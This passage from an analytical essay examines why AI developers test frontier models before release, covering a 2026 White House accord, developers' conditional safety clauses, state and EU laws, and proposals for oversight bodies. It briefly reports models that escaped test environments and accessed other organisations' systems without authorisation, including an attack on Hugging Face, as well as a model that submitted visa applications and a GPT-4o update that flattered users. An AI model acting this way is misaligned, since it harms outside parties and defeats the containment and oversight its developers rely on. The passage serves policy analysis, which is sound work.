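A government institute that tests a model before release can learn more about it than any published report contains. Britain set up such an institute in 2023, and leading developers agreed that November that governments should take part in testing new models. Five months later *Politico* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had still not given the British institute access before a release, while Google DeepMind had given some. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute's American counterpart. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and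 OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them, and published their findings within a month of each release. Rivals thus learned of the tests, but too late to take them into account in that round of releases.

This kind of access was still voluntary in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June 2026 order by President Trump that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before public release, apparently in response to the danger that they could help hackers. A developer that submits a model under such a system delays its release whether or not its rivals submit theirs. Unless the government discloses which firms have taken part, each firm has to guess whether its rivals have.

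### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. They agreed to four layers of control.

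| Layer | Who does the work | What they are responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Each company's own staff | Monitoring what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stopping them from breaking into systems |
| Internal checking | A team within the company | Making sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
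| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Judging whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receiving reports from the staff, the team and the auditors, and making sure that problems are fixed |

The accord carries no penalties and does not require the companies to publish what their auditors find. Trump described it as "morally binding," which Outlook India explains as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. The signatories also left open whether the four layers might later become law. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* points out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before.

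The accord should have made the companies more confident that the others would comply, because one of the competitors wrote it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he circulated a draft before the executives met for lunch at the White House, and that Huang gathered support for it. Trump then published the text with the signatures, which made the promises common knowledge. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, although both had made the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

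The signatories' common knowledge is fairly limited, however. They did not agree on a period of testing before release, so a developer could monitor a model throughout training, release it the day it was finished and still comply with the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also have no common auditor or single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody has defined who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but these definitions are indeed missing. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

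The accord's auditors also do work similar to that of the Responsible Care auditors, who checked chemical companies' management systems with no discernible effect on emissions. Under the accord, an auditor examines whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a developer whose controls were meant to do little could pass. The assessment would be more useful if auditors also tried to make the model do something dangerous and compared the result with what the controls had caught.

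By early December 2026 the companies had agreed on dates but had produced few results. A government task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, began work in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The leaders set up a working group on the accord but discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The warning came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

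On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
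| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 (as an aim) | Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Rivals can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that no company has to finish an audit by any particular date and missing a deadline carries no clear penalty.

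### How well companies kept the earlier promises

The fullest check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published in 2025. They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

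A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible. But a rival's managers, like the researchers, can't count on precautions they have no evidence of, so the scores may be a better measure of how far companies could trust each other than of how carefully each behaved.

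The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In its summer 2025 index, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to a large-scale disaster, such as help with biological weapons. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower.

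Graders do not always agree on which company is more careful. In July 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI rated companies' risk management and gave Meta 22 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute's index of the same month gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The two organisations were measuring somewhat different things, but a customer who wanted to avoid the more careless of the two companies would have had to choose which rating to follow. Hadfield and Weingast's single authority is supposed to solve this problem. Both graders put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so customers and staff who wanted to reward the leaders could have coordinated more easily.

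Individual model releases test the promise to publish more directly. Three cases from 2025 show how much its wording left open to interpretation.

| Model | Release | Report on its safety tests | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, with few details | The first version was experimental, and Google had already tested it |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None of its own | It was not a frontier model, so it needed no separate report |
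| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities, according to a safety adviser |

The public could already use Google's model, but Google treated the full release as the moment when a report was due. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. OpenAI's answer depended on what counts as a new frontier model. Neither company said that it had stopped caring about testing, and rivals could see either a breach or compliance in both cases, depending on which they wanted to see.

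When xAI launched Grok 4 without any account of safety testing, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with practice at other major developers. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both wrote as individuals. Their criticism shows that some people at rival companies believed a developer ought to publish its tests. It is better evidence of a norm than the developers' reports themselves, because people don't usually reproach a competitor for departing from a mere habit. xAI published its report six weeks after the launch, along with an updated safety policy that it had promised for May, but it is unclear whether the criticism influenced the company.

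Publication can also hide a change in the tests. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had limited safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with eight people familiar with the company's testing, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. The people interviewed blamed competition. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is testing more efficiently or rushing.

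| What outsiders can observe | What only the developer knows, unless it chooses to tell |
|---|---|
| The dates of the release and of the report | When testing began, and whether it ended before managers decided to release |
| The tests that the report describes | Tests that the company ran and left out |
| How the released model behaves | How the model behaved before the company added safeguards |
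| The wording of the safety policy | Whether managers followed it when a deadline was near |

Government institutes and hired evaluators can see parts of the right-hand column, but they usually need the developer's consent to publish. The embedded evaluators that some companies have begun to admit would see more. In the six-week case, rivals can observe roughly whether a report exists and whether it looks serious. They would find it hard to tell a firm that tests for one week and writes a good report from a firm that tests for six. By the earlier calculations, firms must be more patient for testing to be self-enforcing when the signal is this poor.

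### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' policies make compliance conditional by letting the company relax a safeguard if competitors lack it. The best-known example is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

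Anthropic's clause has widened over time. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless race by a rogue state, and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also have to press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separated Anthropic's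 commitments that applied regardless of what others did from its recommendations for the whole industry.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly says that some precautions are worth much less to society unless everyone takes them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. All these clauses concern safeguards or pauses more than tests. But a test matters mainly because of what the company will do if the model fails, so a firm that expects a rival to release a model that failed its tests has less reason to count on that rival's testing.

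Such clauses can be read as honest statements of a condition that would have existed anyway. A board under pressure from investors would probably reconsider an expensive safeguard if competitors dropped it, whatever its policy said, and rivals would have guessed as much. If the company writes the condition down, rivals at least learn what would and would not trigger a change. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so if it keeps its word, others can infer from the lack of an announcement that it has not used the clause.

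A clause can even make restraint easier to sustain. Suppose each firm in the six-week case begins its test but releases its model after three weeks if it sees that the other has already released, and each then earns the average of what it would have earned with and without the other's restraint. A firm left to test alone earns 1.5 instead of 0, and the firm that released at once earns 4.5 instead of 6, or 6.5 instead of 10.

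| | Lone skipper would earn 6 | Lone skipper would earn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms test to the end | 8 each | 8 each |
| Firm starts testing, rival releases at once | 1.5 for the firm, 4.5 for the rival | 1.5 for the firm, 6.5 for the rival |
| Both release at once | 3 each | 3 each |
| Belief threshold without the clause | 0.6 | None |
| Belief threshold with the clause | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A clause like this makes it less risky for a firm to start testing. It also reduces what a firm gains by skipping tests, because the other firm soon skips them too. In the right-hand column, the clause turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, much as a pledge that bound a developer only if the other had pledged too did in simulations by Han and colleagues. This result depends on the testing firm noticing the breach halfway through. If it noticed only in the sixth week, the clause would change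 nothing.

The less favourable reading is that a clause lowers everyone's expectations. A manager who thought a rival's safeguard was fixed learns that the rival can drop it, and that its lawyers and directors have considered doing so. If her trust in the rival falls from 0.7 to 0.25, it is below even the lower threshold of 0.3. The damage is greater in a larger group because any one competitor can trigger the clauses. With five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to keep its safeguards, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will not. If the others all relax theirs in response, the least careful company sets the standard for the industry.

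Which effect is stronger depends on what rivals believed before. Those who took Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause at face value had reason to trust it less after February 2026, while those who had never believed it learned little. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published one of these clauses between October 2024 and April 2025. The timing is consistent with each company having looked at the others' policies and concluded that unconditional promises were no longer normal, but also with their lawyers having independently noticed the same problem as the Seoul deadline approached.

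The details of a clause probably matter more than its existence. OpenAI's clause depends on something a rival has done, which others can see and dispute. Anthropic's depends on whether it has a significant lead, by its own estimate of where its rivals stand. Rivals can't easily predict that estimate, and they could keep every safeguard and still lose the benefit of Anthropic's pause by catching up.

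### Why testing spread anyway

Despite these lapses, leading developers test their models far more than the law required in 2023, and they publish much of what they find. One explanation is that each expects the others to do the same. The criticism over Grok 4 and the clauses about rivals both support this explanation, because a company that did not care what others did would have no reason to write either.

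Amodei offers a different explanation, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has recruited many people who were attracted by one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few have done so, he reports, other companies become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He compares these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs them. He calls them "very strong" but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

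Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and a rival's recruiters would have to confirm that they lost people for this reason. The mechanism is plausible, though, because few researchers can train the most capable models and they have several employers to choose from. It also gives a firm a reason to test first, which the assurance game lacks. If being the only one to test brings in recruits worth 2 to the firm, the probability of its rival testing that would justify testing itself falls from 0.6 to 0.33. A firm may then start testing even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

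The recruits stop being an advantage once the rival tests as well. If a lone skipper earns 6, this does no harm, because both firms now do better by continuing to test. If a lone skipper earns 10, recruits worth 2 are not enough to start the norm, because a firm that tests alone then gets 2 and would get 3 by releasing at once. Recruits worth more than 3 would persuade one firm to test, but its rival would still earn 10 by skipping and only 8 by testing, unless it lost recruits worth more than 2 by falling behind. Rewards for getting ahead can therefore start a norm and keep it going in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei evidently doesn't think these rewards are enough, since the same essay proposes legislation that would require testing and auditing. He also notes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

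Self-interest could explain a good deal of testing, even without pressure from rivals or recruits. A developer wants to know whether its model will damage its reputation or help someone steal from its customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models, during evaluations, reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. A company has good reason to find such behaviour before its customers do. In these cases, however, the testing itself allowed the harm, and careful testing now includes keeping the model contained during tests.

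The timing of the promises suggests that companies feared regulation. The Biden administration was preparing an executive order when it announced the 2023 commitments. The signatories of the 2026 accord made theirs amid calls for regulation and mentioned possible legislation in the text. Companies might test to persuade lawmakers that a law is unnecessary, or to prepare for one. Some jurisdictions already require certain developers to publish their safety policies or assess risks, so by 2026 some of the testing was no longer voluntary.

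The evidence so far cannot separate these explanations, partly because several things changed at once. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed nearly as good as the best American ones. Weaker fear of the law or stronger competition could explain why some reports were late or missing that spring. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless kept publishing reports for most of their major models, which suggests that fear of that order was not their main reason for doing so.

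A clearer test would be a change that affected only one of the possible causes.

| Explanation | What should happen if one major developer openly stopped testing | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Each expects the others to test | The others would soon test less | Managers' forecasts about rivals, written before each release, followed by shorter tests when the forecasts were pessimistic |
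| Recruits and customers demand it | The others would keep testing and advertise the fact | Job offers and contracts that a company lost because of its testing |
| Self-interest | Little would change | Equally careful tests of models that no outsider will ever hear about |
| Fear of the law | Testing might increase, in case the scandal brought a statute nearer | Testing that grows when a bill advances and shrinks when it fails |

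The forecasts would be the most valuable of these and easy to collect. Before each release, a company could ask the managers responsible to estimate in writing how likely each named rival was to complete comparable tests, and seal the answers for a few years. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with the length of the tests. No developer is known to do this, and lawyers might advise against it. Without such records, the explanations will remain hard to tell apart, and more than one is probably true. A company may begin to test because of its recruits, continue because it finds the results useful, and give up the most expensive tests when it believes its rivals have done so.

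### Letting rivals see the results

Companies can also reduce the guesswork by testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards external to its models so that the other could study how the models themselves behaved.

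The results were mixed. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that, in tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company therefore had evidence about the other that did not depend on the other's own report. A competitor is also unusually well qualified to inspect a company's models, like the shift supervisors who visit other utilities' nuclear plants, but it has an obvious interest in finding faults.

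All the models were already on the market, so the exercise could not show whether either company had tested them properly before release. Repeating it with unreleased models would answer that question, but it would also reveal their capabilities to a rival weeks before launch. A company could also lose access to its rival's models. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said access for safety evaluations would continue. An exchange that depends on two companies' goodwill is most likely to end when they distrust each other most, which is also when it would be most useful.

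A standing body could make such exchanges routine. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, a few days after making the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying abilities and weaknesses in their systems. The forum has also published guidance on how to carry out safety tests, which helps firms mean the same thing when they promise a test. It does not grade or inspect its members.

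Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the accord's six signatories agreed in December 2026 to coordinate their efforts through the forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls. A common standard would address Desai's objection that two companies can pass very different audits. It would build less trust if each company's results went only to its own directors. The nuclear utilities also kept their ratings secret from the public, but every chief executive heard how the others had done. The reported terms of the accord give a developer no right to see a competitor's audit.

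## Partial laws and outside pressure in place of a single regulator

No court would enforce the promises that six companies made in the White House accord. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that courts can enforce, but each covers only part of what a single regulator would do. Customers, insurers, investors and staff add further pressure. Whether a developer can expect its rivals to test depends on the combined strength of these laws and pressures, and on whether they all penalize the same conduct.

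### Laws that hold a developer to its own plan

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these larger companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. By the time they release a new model, the companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments under the plan, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

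The state does not specify how long a company must test or which tests it must run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take the same approach. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring testing.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
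|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Plans and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Companies with the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Duty before or at release | Publish a summary of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California | Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce serious risks |
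| Who checks | Attorney General | A new office in the financial regulator, and the Attorney General | A yearly outside auditor, the emergency agency and the Attorney General | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American definitions settle some of the arguments of 2025. Under SB 53, a company counts as deploying a model when it lets outsiders use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would now find it harder to offer a powerful model to the public as an experiment and report on it three weeks later, and xAI could not lawfully wait six weeks to report. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on a count of computing operations, which outsiders can't easily make.

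A duty to follow one's own plan can also make the plan more informative. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and test with probability 0.9, and the rest are careless and test with probability 0.1. If companies risk nothing by promising, both kinds promise six weeks of testing, and a rival's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to another company testing, stays at 0.5 whatever it reads. Now suppose that the duty makes careless companies wary of promising what they may not do, so that only 30 per cent of them promise six weeks, compared with 90 per cent of careful companies. A rival that reads a six-week plan can then infer a 75 per cent chance that the company is careful, and its trust rises to 0.7. In the six-week case where a company that alone skips testing earns 6, that is enough to make the rival test. If the plan is vague, the rival's trust falls to 0.2.

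The effect disappears if careful companies also write vague plans. Their lawyers may well recommend this, because the law penalizes companies for breaking a plan but not for writing a weak one. A company that changes its plan also has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a rival in the middle of a six-week test may be relying on a promise the company has already withdrawn. A plan can also include a rival clause. A company that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause still complies with the law if it meets any conditions in the clause, such as announcing the change.

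California's fines add very little. If one unit of profit in the six-week case stands for $100 million, the state's largest fine for one violation lowers the belief threshold from 0.6 to 0.598, even if the state catches every breach. The largest European fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 15 units. That would outweigh anything the firm could gain by skipping tests in that example, if it thought the Commission at all likely to impose the fine.

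Someone also has to find out about a breach, and staff are the most likely to know. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no such protection. In each state, only the Attorney General can seek the fines. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits over violations, so a company that followed its own plan can't sue a rival that didn't.

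SB 53's first year showed both its use and its limits. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports this as a possible violation of the law. The group could make a specific accusation because it had a written commitment to compare with OpenAI's conduct.

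SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the year's most serious known incident. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident mainly when someone has been hurt or the damage is catastrophic. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, considers its narrowness a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen it in August. A firm in an assurance game would want a law that also binds its rivals, but a firm that needed the state's goodwill might support one too.

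Illinois tries to make breaches easier to detect. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check whether the developer has followed its own plan, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with secrets removed. Rivals will learn more from these reports than from the accord's audits, but possibly not until a year or more after a release. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. As under the accord, a developer can pass by following a weak plan.

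### Europe's code as a test of expectations

The European duties are broad, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet them. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their models' most serious risks, usually with the help of independent evaluators, and to report to the Commission's AI Office. Companies signed at different times, so later signatories knew what some of their rivals had decided.

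OpenAI and the French developer Mistral said within days that they would sign. Meta refused on 18 July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Support did not weaken, as it should have if the other firms' willingness had depended on everyone joining. Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, and Google followed on 30 July, although it worried that the rules might slow AI in Europe. Amazon and Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, so it made the same promise on testing as the full signatories.

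Meta's main American competitors signed the code even though Meta refused. This is limited evidence of a norm that holds independently of the law, because Meta still had to obey the AI Act and would have to show its compliance in some other way. The signatories gave up little by signing when Meta did not, and they gained a simpler way to satisfy the Commission. Their decisions suggest that a voluntary code can survive one refusal when a law binds the company that refused. They do not show how long any company kept testing afterwards, or what would have happened if Meta had been free to skip the tests.

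### When a broken promise is a deception

Laws against deceiving the public apply to safety promises even where no AI statute does. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then demanded documents from OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about safety while it developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

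Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes. That remedy could cost far more than an SB 53 fine, but it would not always deter. In the six-week case, where a firm that alone skips testing earns 10, the remedy takes away the 2 it gained by skipping. If the state wins only half the time, the firm still expects 9 from skipping, compared with 8 from testing. To deter the firm, a court would have to take more than the gain or catch nearly every breach.

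The suit also matters for what developers expect of officials. In Basu's classroom game, citizens complied only if they believed the official would otherwise punish them, and California has an unusually strong reason not to punish AI developers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. By suing OpenAI anyway, the Attorney General has given other developers some reason to take his threats seriously, though he hasn't won yet.

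The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, began its own inquiry into AI developers in 2026. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that spells out what the company must do, then seek fines if the company disobeys. Rivals could rely on such an order more easily than on the original promise. A company can still avoid deception law by promising less, though SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring a plan.

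### Insurers, customers, investors and staff

Insurers helped discipline nuclear utilities by making INPO membership a condition of cover. By contrast, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Exclusions may make business customers more cautious, but they don't make testing by developers a condition of cover.

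Customers have changed release decisions, though not always in favour of caution. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Some of its own testers had felt before the release that something was wrong, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would hold back future releases for such problems. Four months later it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored the older model for paying customers after many users protested that they missed it. In both cases users reacted to behaviour they could see, but they can't see whether a model is able to help make a weapon.

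Experts can point out less visible faults. In 2024 Microsoft planned to ship Recall, a feature that kept a searchable record of what appeared on a computer's screen. Security researchers showed that attackers could steal the record, and Microsoft postponed the release a few days before the planned date. It released Recall to the public the following April, with stronger protections. This episode is close to what a testing norm requires, but it concerned one product's security, and the researchers could examine an early version, which outsiders can't do when a developer keeps a model secret until launch.

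In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after the Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Such investor reactions give a company a reason to check its advertisements, but a much weaker reason to spend six weeks looking for dangerous abilities that investors may never hear about, while a rival's product is already on sale.

Employees can change a company's decisions when enough of them act together. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew a military AI contract after thousands of employees objected. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Employees could enforce a norm of testing models before release, but only if they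 wanted to. Neither dispute was about such testing, and at OpenAI employees overruled the board, which was supposed to put safety ahead of profit.

### What several weak enforcers add up to

Suppose four enforcers each have a 20 per cent chance of imposing a penalty of 1 on a careless firm. The expected penalty is 0.8, the same as from one regulator with an 80 per cent chance of imposing that penalty. If a firm that skips testing alone earns 6, either arrangement lowers the belief threshold from 0.6 to 0.44. Losing one of the four enforcers raises the threshold only to 0.48, which still makes testing the safer choice for firms that are very unsure of each other. Losing the single regulator returns it to 0.6. If a firm that skips testing alone earns 10, however, an expected penalty of 0.8 is too small, because at least 2 is needed.

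Penalties add up like this only if the enforcers punish the same conduct. California punishes a company for breaking its plan, deception law punishes it for lying, and customers punish it when they see its product behave badly. A developer that promises one week of testing, does it, reports it honestly and releases a popular model escapes all three. The European duty to test is the main exception among the laws, so the Commission's readiness to use its new powers is especially important.

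State enforcement of AI laws could well disappear. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules override some of them. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Utah considered a bill much like SB 53, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

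The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her party won both houses in November. So a developer planning a release for 2028 can't yet know whether its rivals will face an Illinois audit.

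### Four designs for a common body

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers had all said publicly that they wanted outsiders to examine the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals. Altman, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised Demis Hassabis's proposal, which is good evidence that they think rivals should test their models, but weaker evidence that they expect rivals to do so.

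| Proposal | Who would examine models | What would happen to a developer that failed | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: a standards body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers | A body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees | Nothing formal at first; later it might lose access to the market | Oversight at first, and a law for the compulsory stage |
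| Amodei: an agency like the one that certifies aircraft | The agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | The government could block or reverse the release | A law from the first day |
| Altman: a forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency | An American-led international body that certifies companies and countries | It could lose access to frontier models and markets | Agreement among several governments |
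| Licensed private regulators | Competing private bodies that a government licenses | It would lose the approval it needs to operate | A law that makes developers choose a regulator, and inspection of the regulators |

Hassabis's first stage comes closest to the body in Hadfield and Weingast's model, which declares what is wrong and leaves punishment to others. That body mainly needs a classification that developers and their customers all know and accept. It could be enough in an assurance game, particularly if it announced when each developer had handed over its model. But it could not stop a firm that would gain by skipping tests even if its customers objected. FINRA itself doesn't rely on goodwill, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join.

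The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can declare that a country has broken its obligations, but it cannot enforce compliance itself and refers serious cases to the United Nations Security Council. Altman's forum would likewise classify conduct and depend on governments and companies to withhold access. Its weak point would be that a government could keep buying from a developer the forum had rejected.

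Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Because his design would bar companies from releasing a model without a certificate, enforcers could look for uncertified releases, which everyone can see, instead of skipped tests, which are easy to hide. The difficulty would then be making sure that a certificate reflects adequate testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would rate evaluators and assign them to developers so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

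The same danger applies to licensed private regulators, an idea that Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed in 2019. Competition would reward them for finding cheaper and better ways to test, but it would also reward leniency unless the government measured results and withdrew licences. The regulators could also reach conflicting verdicts, so the state would have to act as the final authority that Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need.

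### Confusion and cost

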